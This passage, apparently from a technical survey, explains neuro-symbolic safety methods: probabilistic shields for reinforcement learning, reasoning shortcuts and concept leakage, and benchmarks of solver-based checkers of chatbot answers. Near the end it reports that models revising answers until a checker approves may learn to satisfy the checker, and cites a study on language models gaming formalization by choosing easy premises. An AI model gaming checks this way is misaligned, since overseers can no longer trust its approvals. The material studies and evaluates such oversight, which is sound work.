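A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely the violation is. For a robot on a slippery floor, that may rule out almost every action. Researchers have therefore designed shields that tolerate some risk, but these designs provide different guarantees.

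*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) builds on the same idea as the predictor. Neural networks supply the probabilities of facts, and a logic program uses them to compute the probability that each action is safe. The shield multiplies this by the agent's probability of choosing the action, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

In the driving example, going on is safe with probability 0.24, and braking is always safe. Suppose the agent would go on 90 per cent of the time. Multiplying each action's probability by its probability of being safe gives 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.216 for going on and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for braking. After rescaling, the car goes on 68 per cent of the time, even though the rules probably require it to stop. *Think Smart, Act SMARL! Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these shields make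 unsafe actions less frequent instead of blocking them fully. Training can reduce the agent's own preference for such actions, but an overseer may expect much more from something called a shield.

Probabilistic logic shields also typically look only one or a few steps ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends them to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A learned estimator predicts the probability that the manoeuvre will be safe from start to finish. On the larger of two simulated city maps, an estimator trained in advance brought violations close to zero. These experiments assumed that the rules were correct and used noise-free sensors. The shield also inherits any errors the learned estimator makes. The formal guarantees of *ProSh* (2025), a related method, likewise hold only to the extent that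 its learned estimate of risk is accurate.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, require a stronger guarantee, a fixed limit on the total probability of ever reaching a bad state. They prove that no shield can always enforce such a limit without interfering with some agents that already meet it. In their example, an agent ends up in room A or room B with equal probability, and in each room it can choose a safe action or one that certainly causes harm. The limit on the probability of harm is 50 per cent. An agent that would take the harmful action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to cause harm. The shield observes only the agent's current room. If it allows the harmful action in both rooms, it isn't safe, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an agent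 that would cause harm only there and so was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always keep to the limit and allow as much as they can within it. In one simulation of a delivery drone, the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state was 20 per cent. A strict shield allowed only 21 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield based on an older rule of thumb allowed all of them, but the probability of reaching a bad state was 24 per cent. One of the new shields allowed 66 per cent and kept the probability at 20 per cent. That shield relied on complete knowledge of the simulated environment, which a real drone operator wouldn't have.

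### What the guarantees depend on

As Marra and colleagues note, all these guarantees assume that the specification captures what its users want. The water tank's specification has no temperature requirement, so a tank full of cold water would satisfy it. Proofs don't reveal missing requirements, but a person who reads four short formulas may notice one. This is probably the clearest benefit of readability that checkability can't provide.

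The model of the environment has to be correct too. If water can flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, the shield's limit of 93 litres is too high. Alshiekh and colleagues build this condition into the game by counting any behaviour outside the model as a win for the system, so the proof does not cover what happens after such behaviour.

Engineers rarely know the exact probabilities in an environment, so they estimate them from samples. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true value with a stated confidence, and build the shield for the worst values in the intervals. If a robot never slips in 100 trials, for example, a 95 per cent interval for the probability of slipping still runs from 0 to about 3.6 per cent. In simulations that included the game Pacman, shields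 built on single estimates often missed the required level of safety with few or moderate numbers of samples. The interval shields met it, but agents using them earned less reward, and with very few samples the intervals were sometimes too wide to build a shield at all. Samples alone also can't show that an event is impossible, so engineers have to know which events can occur or assume a minimum probability for each event that can.

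Perception is the remaining condition, and often the weakest. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use intervals for the errors of a neural network that reads the sensors. They work through a case with two states, which one can picture as an aircraft that is either on or off the centreline of a runway. The shield starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the aircraft is on the line. The network then produces a reading that occurs 70 to 90 per cent of the time when the aircraft is on the line and 20 to 40 per cent of the time when it isn't. The lowest probability that fits these figures is

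(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and the highest is about 0.87. The shield relies on the lowest. If an action is safe only on the line, the shield allows it when the designers require a probability of 50 per cent and blocks it when they require 60.

The guarantee holds if the network's true error rates lie within the intervals. Fog or a new camera could push the rates outside those intervals, and the proof would not show it. Scarbro and Mangal found that the guaranteed version of their method was too slow for their largest test models. A faster version based on sampling could handle larger models but doesn't have the same guarantee.

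In the refund assistant, small perception errors add up. Suppose the language model gets each of the five facts right 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The rules then receive a fully correct set with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 per cent. Of 1,000 requests, about 96 contain at least one wrong fact, and the rules process them the same way as the rest. Not every error changes the refund. For example, a purchase date that is off by one day rarely matters. If errors tend to occur together, for instance in badly written messages, a larger share of the sets is fully correct, up to 98 per cent.

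Reducing the number of inputs the language model has to guess would raise the 90 per cent, but adding rules wouldn't. The shop could look up the purchase date, price and membership from the order number, leaving the language model to supply only the order number and the condition. It would get both right about 96 per cent of the time. Machine-checked mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof doesn't depend on data from sensors or customers.

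A system of reasoning is sound if everything it derives follows from its premises, and complete if it can derive everything that follows. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, preserve both properties while using a language model to supply the truth values of basic statements. For each statement, the model outputs separate judgments on whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. The logic tolerates contradictions, so one conflict doesn't make every statement provable. Their prototype found 92 contradictions that corresponded to medically significant errors in a knowledge base on the safety of medicines, which had 228 stated and 712 inferred statements. One error was the inference that opioids are not addictive. Soundness didn't prevent these errors, because they followed from what the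 knowledge base contained. The language model's judgments exposed them, and a person could then look for the faulty premise.

### From parts to the whole

A system may lack a valid guarantee even if each of its components has one. Heck and colleagues show this with the two rooms. One shield allows the harmful action only in room A and another only in room B, so each keeps the probability of harm at or below 50 per cent. A combined shield that allows whatever either allows lets an agent cause harm with certainty. They also prove that replacing one safe shield with another during a run can make the run unsafe, even though every shield in the sequence is safe on its own, a risk that an engineer updating a running system could easily miss.

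A guarantee for single steps has a similar limit. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) presents a shield with a local safety guarantee, but the researchers had to measure the agent's overall safety separately.

One remedy, from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, is to give the agent a budget for the probability of a violation, which it must divide among the possible next situations before it knows which one will occur. In the example with the two rooms, the agent could assign the whole budget to A and none to B. The shield would then permit the harmful action in A and block it in B, which keeps the total risk at 50 per cent. This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent has to declare in advance where it will take its risks, and an ordinary shield lacks that information.

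The refund assistant needs something similar if the shop adds a second assistant that grants goodwill vouchers, also with a limit of 200 euros. A customer could get a refund of 190 euros and a voucher for 190 euros on the same order. Both assistants would have followed their rules, but nobody would have approved the total of 380 euros. To prevent this, the shop needs a rule about the total for each order and a shared record that both assistants update before they pay.

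According to Marra and colleagues, it is still an open research problem when guarantees for neural models, symbolic tools and the software around them extend to the complete system. If a full proof is not possible, they suggest bounds on probabilities, certificates for single components, or guarantees limited to stated operating conditions. None of these covers the people involved. For example, the shop can prove that a large refund waits for the approver, but not that she reads the message before approving it.

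## When the symbols do not mean what their names say

A proof that a car always stops for pedestrians is about a value named "pedestrian", so it protects people only if the network sets that value to "yes" when someone is in the road. Researchers call the link between a symbol and the thing it names symbol grounding, and the usual way of training a neuro-symbolic predictor does little to ensure it. Labelling every concept in every picture is expensive, so engineers often supply only pictures and correct decisions, and the network has to learn the concepts from those.

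Marconato and colleagues illustrate a reasoning shortcut with the rule that a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network in their example labels both pedestrians and red lights as red lights. The rule still gives the correct answer, "stop", in both cases, so training does not correct the mislabeling.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the same concepts with a different rule. Suppose an engineer installs the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians.

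| Scene | Network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency | Correct for the ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | go | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | go | stop |

The ambulance drives at pedestrians even though its rules are correct. Testing the ordinary car could not have revealed the fault, because that car never makes a wrong decision.

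The traces mislead an overseer well before that. When the car stops for a child, the trace lists a red light as the reason. She may notice the error if she has the picture next to the trace, but if she reads only traces, she sees plausible reasons for correct decisions. She also can't correct the car if it brakes for a figure on a billboard, because setting "pedestrian" to "no" changes nothing when it is already "no". A program could even prove that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is "yes", but this wouldn't show that the car stops for the child.

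Shortcuts harm explanation and reuse, which are much of the reason for having readable concepts. They do not harm someone who needs only correct decisions under the original rule. Marconato and colleagues stress that a predictor with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without, and that its decisions still obey the rules.

### Counting the relabellings

Two yes-or-no concepts allow four situations. A relabelling maps each real situation to the one the network outputs. To keep every decision right, the network must label an empty road as empty, since only that label leads to "go". It can label each of the other three situations as any of those three, because they all lead to "stop". This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 relabellings, of which one is intended and the other 26 are shortcuts.

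If *M* situations lead to the same decision, they multiply the number of relabellings by *M*ᴹ. Adding a third hazard to the driving rule, such as a closed barrier, makes seven situations require a stop, which allows 7⁷ = 823,543 relabellings.

Now suppose each concept has its own detector, which receives only its own object as input. A detector can be correct, reversed, always "yes" or always "no", so two detectors have 16 possible combinations. On an empty road both must report "no", or the car would stop. When there is only a pedestrian, the light detector still reports "no", so the pedestrian detector must report "yes" for the car to stop. The same argument applies to the light detector, so only the intended combination remains possible.

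Both counts assume that every picture shows clearly which situation holds, that the rule gives one decision for each situation, and that all four situations occur in training. They also assume that the network reports the same situation the same way every time and gets every decision right. The figure of 27 further assumes that the network is flexible enough to learn any relabelling. Separate detectors also need a person or a program to isolate each object in the picture first. Marconato and colleagues point out that, for real street scenes, this means using either hand-drawn boxes, which are seldom available, or an object-detection program, which makes its own errors.

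The result can change if one assumption fails. For example, if no training picture shows a pedestrian without a red light, the pedestrian detector can always report "no" and the car will still stop for the light. Separate detectors also don't suffice for every rule. If the answer depends on whether exactly one of two things is present, reversing both detectors' outputs leaves every answer unchanged.

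### Why more data need not help

All 27 relabellings fit every picture, so a million more pictures with the same labels would not help identify the intended one. Marconato and colleagues present the general result that even unlimited data do not single out the intended concepts if the rules lead from several sets of concepts to the same decision and the network is flexible enough. How many shortcuts remain depends on the rules, the training data, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) and the family of functions the network can learn.

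A small arithmetic task, adapted from theirs, shows all four. A network reads pictures of handwritten digits one at a time and learns only from the sum of each pair. The training data contain 3 and 2, which make 5, and 4 and 5, which make 9. Two digits can make 5 in six ways and 9 in ten ways, so 60 readings of these four digits fit the data. In one, the network reads 3 as 1, 2 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6.

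Adding new combinations of digits to the data can rule out wrong readings, but repeating the existing combinations cannot. If the data also include 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, the first sum determines the reading of 5, the readings of the other digits follow, and only the correct reading remains.

Richer rules help too. If the labels also include whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 of the 60 readings remain. Adding the product instead, as Marconato and colleagues prefer, leaves four, because swapping 2 and 3, or 4 and 5, changes neither the sum nor the product. They incorrectly say this leaves only the intended reading. Using the sum, product and comparison together leaves one.

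Changing the loss excludes a different group of readings. Engineers can penalise the network when another network cannot redraw the digits from its readings. This excludes any reading that gives two different digits the same name, but not the false reading above, which gives all four digits different names. The family of functions matters because a network that looked at both pictures at once could also mix up which digit came first. Reading the pictures separately prevents that.

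If these measures leave only the intended relabelling, then under the assumptions above a probabilistic predictor that fits the data perfectly has the right concepts. Real networks don't fit perfectly. For some tasks in which the network reads each object separately, including full digit addition, Wang and colleagues proved that the concept error for *k* objects is at most a constant times the *k*-th root of the decision error, a result Marconato and colleagues reproduce. Ignoring the constant, a network that gets 1 per cent of sums of two digits wrong might still misread 10 per cent of the digits.

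### Shortcuts as symmetries

Swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" throughout the driving rule does not change the rule. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries of this kind. They focus on the case where each output of the network stands for exactly one concept and no two outputs stand for the same concept.

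In the main example, four outputs should stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only constraints are that the first and fourth add up to 3, and that the second and third do too. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, because 0 and 3 can be either the first and fourth outputs or the second and third, and each pair can come in either order.

Takemura and colleagues prove that a set of constraints can be free of shortcuts only if every exchange of two concepts violates the constraints, but that this condition is not sufficient. For example, suppose three outputs must count upwards in a circle, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two concepts breaks the count, but moving all three one step round the circle preserves it.

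Before anyone trains a network, a solver can search for every alternative to the intended assignment of meanings to the network's outputs. When it finds one, a repair program fixes the meaning of an output on which the two assignments differ, and the search runs again. In the example with eight assignments, two labels are enough. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two candidates, and learning what the second output means decides between them. In bad cases, people have to label every output on which the candidates disagree. The search can also take very long, because deciding whether a set of constraints is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

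The analysis needs explicit constraints and a designer who can state what the symbols are meant to mean. If it allows only one concept per output, it would miss the driving network that merges pedestrians with red lights, but the solver can also search for merged concepts.

### How often shortcuts occur and what removes them

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often shortcuts occur in real applications. Marconato and colleagues call the frequency difficult to gauge, but they cite many experiments in which ordinary training produced shortcuts.

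*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports how accurately several predictors identified concepts in tasks from rsbench. Because rsbench was built to study shortcuts, the results show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In MNIST-EvenOdd, networks learn handwritten digits from the sums of a limited set of pairs. Four kinds of predictor identified between 3 and 13 per cent of the digits correctly, when guessing would give about 10. In Kand-Logic, which involves three shapes and three colours, three predictors got 35 to 39 per cent of the concepts right, barely above guessing.

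They also compared remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The scores below are F1 scores for the concepts, which combine the share of a network's identifications that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Logic Tensor Networks are predictors that treat truth as a matter of degree.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
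| Redrawing the picture from the concepts | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Rewarding an even spread of concepts | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and every 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Even spread and these labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

**Prototypes** are labelled examples of each concept. The network turns an image into a point in space and favours the concept whose examples lie nearest. Here one labelled image per digit was enough. Ordinary networks pretrained on the same images and more than 150 altered copies reached only 0.39 to 0.55 with these three predictors. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one labelled example per concept, and prepares the rules in advance so that the computation needed to evaluate the training objective doesn't grow with the number of symbolic operations.

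Prototypes depend on pictures of the same concept ending up close together. They work best when every concept has an example, but they still help when some concepts have none. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog scored 0.25 without prototypes, 0.94 with examples of every concept, 0.65 when one concept had none, and 0.42 when two had none.

Real street scenes are much harder. For BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam pictures, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, or 2,646 yes-or-no answers. The concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported spread of the results was larger than this gain. Prototypes did reduce the share of concept values that the network never used, from 82 to 35 per cent. According to the overview by Marconato and colleagues, no remedy tried on BDD-OIA removes all shortcuts.

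**Concept labels** are the most direct remedy. But in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelling every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have more than two million combinations. Partial labelling may achieve little. In the table, labelling every 4 and every 9 was nearly useless without a second remedy.

**Training on several tasks at once** requires tasks that complement one another and correct answers for each. The ambulance rule would be a good second task for the driving network. If the training data gave the correct action for every scene under both rules, only the two situations with a pedestrian would still share the same pair of answers. The 27 relabellings would fall to 2² = 4. When a pedestrian is present, the three remaining shortcuts could misreport whether there is also a red light, but this would not change the correct action under either rule.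 Marconato and colleagues list this remedy as successful on digit arithmetic and untested on the other tasks they compare.

**Ensembles** don't remove shortcuts, but they flag the concepts that shortcuts affect. The *bears* method trains several concept networks to find different solutions. One network may label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Their average is then uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which the networks agree. Five to ten networks were enough in experiments, so the main extra work is training that many. Agreement doesn't prove that a concept is right, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut. Engineers can also use the uncertainty to choose which concepts people should label. This takes fewer labels than choosing by a single network's confidence, which is often misleading.

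A single network may be unable to express such doubt if its designers treat the concepts as independent. When there is a pedestrian, it would need to represent that one concept or the other is present, without favouring either. But giving each concept an independent probability of 0.5 also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, so the car might go. Training penalises this and pushes the network towards a confident answer that may be wrong.

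Designers can also change how the rules connect to the network. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each output to one logical statement and report fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. In one of their tests, the network has no labelled 6s, only the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6s if it never recognises a 9 in a picture that has been turned upside down.

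### Hidden information in concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models usually have labels for their concepts, but they can still suffer from leakage, where a concept's value carries information not covered by the concept's name. This can happen because the values are usually numbers rather than yes-or-no answers, and the decimals can hold extra information. The model typically computes its decision as a weighted sum of these values, with learned weights, so the extra information can affect the decision.

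Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, give the example of a model that classifies photographs of celebrities as male or female. The model's value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team in the picture, because that helps with the classification. A reader of the trace would think age had influenced the result.

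To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues start with the concepts that have least to do with the decision. They train one simple classifier on the true values of these concepts and another on the model's values. If the second does better, the model's values contain extra information. They then add the remaining concepts one at a time and average the gaps in performance. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the extra information directly, but they have validated their measure mainly on artificial data.

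*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs by how much more a predicted concept reveals about the decision than the concept's true value does. In a single training run of each design, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052, two richer designs scored about 0.10 and 0.11, and a fourth, ECBM, scored only 0.002. ECBM scored this low because it predicts the decision from the image and not from its concepts. A low score can therefore mislead, since the concept values in such a model may be clean without being the reason for the decision.

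Designers can stop most leakage by rounding each concept to "yes" or "no" before the decision. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this rounding as an improvised bottleneck. Rounding may reduce accuracy when the named concepts don't contain everything the task needs, so some designs add a second path around the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that cutting this path can make the decisions substantially worse. Debole and colleagues also mention settings in which leakage made a model respond better to corrections, so researchers don't agree that leakage is always a fault.

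Fixed rules limit the problem. In the refund assistant, the condition is one of three words, and the rules use it only to look up a percentage. A model that learns its own rules can get both the concepts and the rules wrong in ways that cancel out. For example, a model might be trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, using data that never pair an even first digit with an odd second one. If odd is 1 and even is 0, the model can learn to subtract the second value from the first instead of adding them, which gives the right answer for every training example but −1 for the missing combination. Concept labels don't prevent this error, because the model already identifies each digit correctly as odd or even.

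### Concepts from pretrained models

Foundation models, which are trained on huge collections of text or images, could help avoid the cost of labelling concepts. A vision-language model has already been trained on many pictures of pedestrians paired with the word "pedestrian", independently of the driving rule. Marconato and colleagues expect this training to act partly as concept labelling and partly as training on many tasks at once. If so, the model should rarely confuse pedestrians with red lights.

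In *Concept-RuleNet*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2025) try to strengthen the connection further. Earlier systems used a language model to suggest symbols from category names alone. Their system first extracts visual concepts from a sample of the training images and uses them to guide the choice of symbols. Another model then checks how strongly each symbol is present in a new image.

Tests of the concepts themselves are less encouraging. Debole and colleagues examined bottleneck models that learned their concepts from vision-language models, using three datasets that also had expert labels. The automatic labels could differ considerably from the experts', even when experts had written the concept descriptions. Many models made correct decisions from poor concepts, and even accurate concepts could have leakage and other faults. The experiments used models such as CLIP and Grounding DINO,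 which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the error rates may well have fallen since. In 2026, Marra and colleagues still warned that bottlenecks built this way can inherit mismatched meanings from the pretrained model. Stein and colleagues, cited by Marconato and colleagues, report that language models that write both the concepts and the program for a task can also invent badly grounded symbols and still get accurate results.

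Training after pretraining can change what a model's symbols mean. The refund assistant's language model learned the word "faulty" from ordinary text, so it may misread a message but is not especially likely to confuse "faulty" with "unopened". If the shop then trains it further on past messages and the refunds that staff paid, the model could start labelling every faulty item "unopened" and still get every refund right, because both kinds of item earn the full price. Checking its labels against a few dozen messages labelled by hand would expose the change. Without that check, the shop might resell broken headphones as new and only discover the problem when a customer complains.

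## Benchmark tests of components that check language model answers

A shop can let a language model answer customers' questions about refunds in its own words and have a solver check each answer before it goes out. The solver needs the shop's policy and the answer translated into logic. Language models can now write both translations, which makes such checkers much easier to build. But either translation can be wrong, so researchers have tested these checkers by counting the right and wrong answers they let through.

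Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a checker of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. It announced the general release in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

### From a written policy to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service works. Before any customer asks a question, a program splits the policy document into passages. A language model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes them as typed variables and rules, with a plain description of each variable. If the logic is malformed, the model receives the error message and tries again. A program then merges the rules from all the passages into one set.

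Experts on the policy can check these rules before they are used. A program warns of contradictory rules and unused variables. The experts can read each rule in logic or in "if … then" English. Fixed templates produce the English, so no language model can distort it. The experts can also test the rules with questions whose answers they know, or have the solver generate test cases. A generated case is already in logic, so if its verdict looks wrong to an expert, the mistake must be in the rules and not in the translation of an answer. Reading every rule is realistic only for short policies, since one 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

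When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer asserts). The solver compares the translations by meaning, so two formulas can agree even if they look different. By default all three must agree. The solver then tests the conclusion against the rules and returns one of these verdicts, or reports that the text is too complex:

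| Verdict | Meaning | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | the conclusion follows from the premises and rules | the rules that prove it |
| Invalid | the conclusion contradicts them | the rules that refute it |
| Satisfiable | the conclusion may be true or false | a scenario for each |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules | the conflicting rules |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree | two translations and a case that separates them |
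| No translation | the rules have no variables for the text | the untranslated text |

An and colleagues give the example of a park that charges 50 dollars, or 75 per cent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 per cent off but pay a 10-dollar processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the price with credits, which come in packs of five, cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar each. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25 per cent off. Visitors pay 10 per cent tax on whatever they spend. A senior with 35.40 dollars asks a chatbot whether she can visit in the low season, and it answers no.

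- Without credits, she pays 37.50 × 0.60 + 10 = 32.50 dollars, or 35.75 with tax.
- With 15 credits, the price is 37.50 × 0.75 + 10 = 38.125 dollars. The credits cover 15 dollars of it and cost her 9, so she spends 32.125 dollars, or 35.34 with tax.

She can afford the visit only if she buys credits. The verdict is "satisfiable" and comes with two scenarios that differ in the credits, so a reader can see what the chatbot overlooked. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both approved the chatbot's answer when An and colleagues asked them to judge it. Both mentioned the credits but dismissed them because the discount would shrink, and neither worked out the total.

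According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a "valid" verdict applies only to the parts of a text that the policy's variables capture. A student's claim that he may hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note could be judged valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. The service doesn't block anything, so the application has to act on the verdict. AWS suggests sending valid answers, asking the user about ambiguous or incomplete ones, and having the model rewrite the rest. Greenlight, a newer AWS service in preview, does block agents' tool calls that break a policy, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

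### The ConditionalQA-logic test

An and colleagues tested the checks on questions about long documents, where many answers are right only under stated conditions. They made faulty answers from correct ones by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging conditions that contradict each other. Including some questions that the documents don't answer, the test set had 377 valid and 186 faulty cases. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had vetted beforehand.

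For comparison, language models judged the same answers directly from the documents. In the table, a refusal is any verdict other than "valid".

| Checker | Correct approvals | Wrong approvals | Correct refusals | Wrong refusals | Soundness | Recall | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 548 | 962 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
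| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 531 | 814 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 528 | 765 | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 509 | 509 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 7.3% |
| A checker that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 558 | 1,131 | 100% | 0% | – |

An and colleagues use "soundness" in a special sense, to mean 1 minus the share of all decisions, including refusals, that are wrong approvals. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions give 99.4 per cent, and a checker that approves nothing scores 100. They acknowledge that this rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that the checker approves. Someone who has just received an approval will care more about the last column, which shows that about one approval in 18 was wrong.

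AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy in detecting correct responses" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In this test, the checks detected 14.9 per cent of the correct responses, and 42.4 per cent of all their decisions were right. The advertised figure resembles the soundness score, but most buyers would not take "accuracy" to mean soundness.

The judge with extended thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.5, approved almost four times as many valid answers as the solver's checks did, and five times as many faulty ones. The error rates per approval were close, at 7.3 per cent for the judge and 5.6 per cent for the checks. The 95 per cent interval for the checks' rate is about 3 to 10 per cent, and the real uncertainty is larger because each case counts three times. The test therefore doesn't establish that the solver's approvals are more reliable than the judge's.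 The checks made fewer wrong approvals mainly because they approved far fewer answers. With a single translation, the checks performed almost the same as three judges who had to agree.

The share of approvals that are wrong also depends on how often the chatbot errs. In the test, a third of the answers were faulty. If a shop's chatbot erred only 5 per cent of the time and the checker's other rates stayed the same, the checks would approve about 142 correct answers and one wrong one per thousand answers. If half the chatbot's answers were wrong, they would approve about 75 correct answers and nine wrong ones per thousand.

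When AWS first presented the tool in 2024, Peter van der Putten of the software company Pegasystems asked why the company didn't simply give the rules to the language model, as quoted in ITPro's *AWS wants to drastically cut down AI hallucinations*. An and colleagues tried something similar, showing three judges the extracted rules in place of the document. The judges were wrong in 6.5 per cent of their approvals, and their recall was 24.7 per cent, so they were nearly as reliable as the checks and approved more.

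Van der Putten answered that a company may want a separate layer of control, which fits the results better than a claim of superior accuracy. An approval from the checks includes the formulas and rules, so another program can repeat the proof, and a refusal often includes a counterexample. A judge gives a verdict and a paragraph of reasons, which may not be what led to the verdict.

*PL-Guard* (2026) found a similar trade-off between caution and usefulness in a different task, blocking unsafe replies. In its system, a language model estimates the probability of each fact relevant to a hand-written policy, and probabilistic rules determine whether to block the reply. The system let through 0.5 per cent of unsafe replies, compared with 6.0 per cent for a language model judge, but wrongly refused 14.4 per cent of harmless requests, compared with 5.2 per cent for the judge.

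### What redundancy, vetting and feedback add

Requiring three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct ones from 317 to 169, a loss of almost nine correct approvals for each wrong one avoided. The three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average, and comparing them can't catch a misreading that all three models share.

In a case study of the airline Ryanair's refund policy, people spent several person-hours vetting the rules. On 62 test answers, this reduced wrong approvals from two to none and raised correct approvals from 11 to 20 out of a possible 44. The people vetting the rules had already run some of these tests, though about a third were held back. Only 18 of the answers were faulty, so the true rate of approving faulty answers could still be up to about 15 per cent.

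The work also found problems in the policy that no translator could have solved. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours but leaves unclear whether passengers who flew anyway qualify. An early sentence also denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while a later section grants one to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had turned both into rules without exceptions. Testing an answer about denied boarding returned the verdict "impossible" and showed the two rules side by side, so an expert could see which one needed an exception, a benefit of readable rules that an error rate doesn't measure.

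Low recall would matter less if the chatbot could use the feedback to repair its answers. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9 to 46 per cent. Revision worked best on answers first marked "invalid" or "satisfiable" and never repaired one marked "impossible".

However, the checks themselves decided which revised answers were valid, so a model that keeps revising until they approve may be learning to satisfy the checker. On ConditionalQA-logic, ten rounds of revision raised the approval rate from 10.5 to 23.6 per cent, but a panel of three language model judges disagreed with roughly two in five of the final approvals. The panel also rejects many good answers, so its disagreement is weak evidence that the approvals were wrong. Human labels are more informative, though there are few of them. Annotators had marked 14 questions as unanswerable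 from the documents. After revision, the checks approved an answer to one of these questions, the panel approved answers to nine, and each of three single-model methods approved answers to all 14. Repeated revision therefore seems much less likely to get an unsupported answer approved by the solver than by the other methods.

### How translations go wrong

Autoformalization errors are easy to miss because the faulty formula usually looks fine. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) describes some typical errors. A model may write "like" in one formula and "likes" in another, which a solver treats as unrelated. It may also invent a premise or drop the words "for all".

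A wrong formula can even be provable. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum, meaning that at some point its value is at least as high as everywhere else. If a translator reverses the order of two phrases, the formula means that for every point there is some point where the value is at least as high. This is true of any function, since a point can be compared with itself. Lean accepts both versions as well formed, and a computer can prove both.

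Models could exploit this by choosing premises that make a proof easy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) looked for such gaming and found it rare, even in conditions designed to provoke it. Translators that correct mistakes may be a bigger danger. *FaithformBench* (2026) points out that a translator used for checking has to preserve the mistakes in a text. If the refund chatbot promises members 90 days and the translator writes 60 because that is the policy, the solver will approve a false promise.

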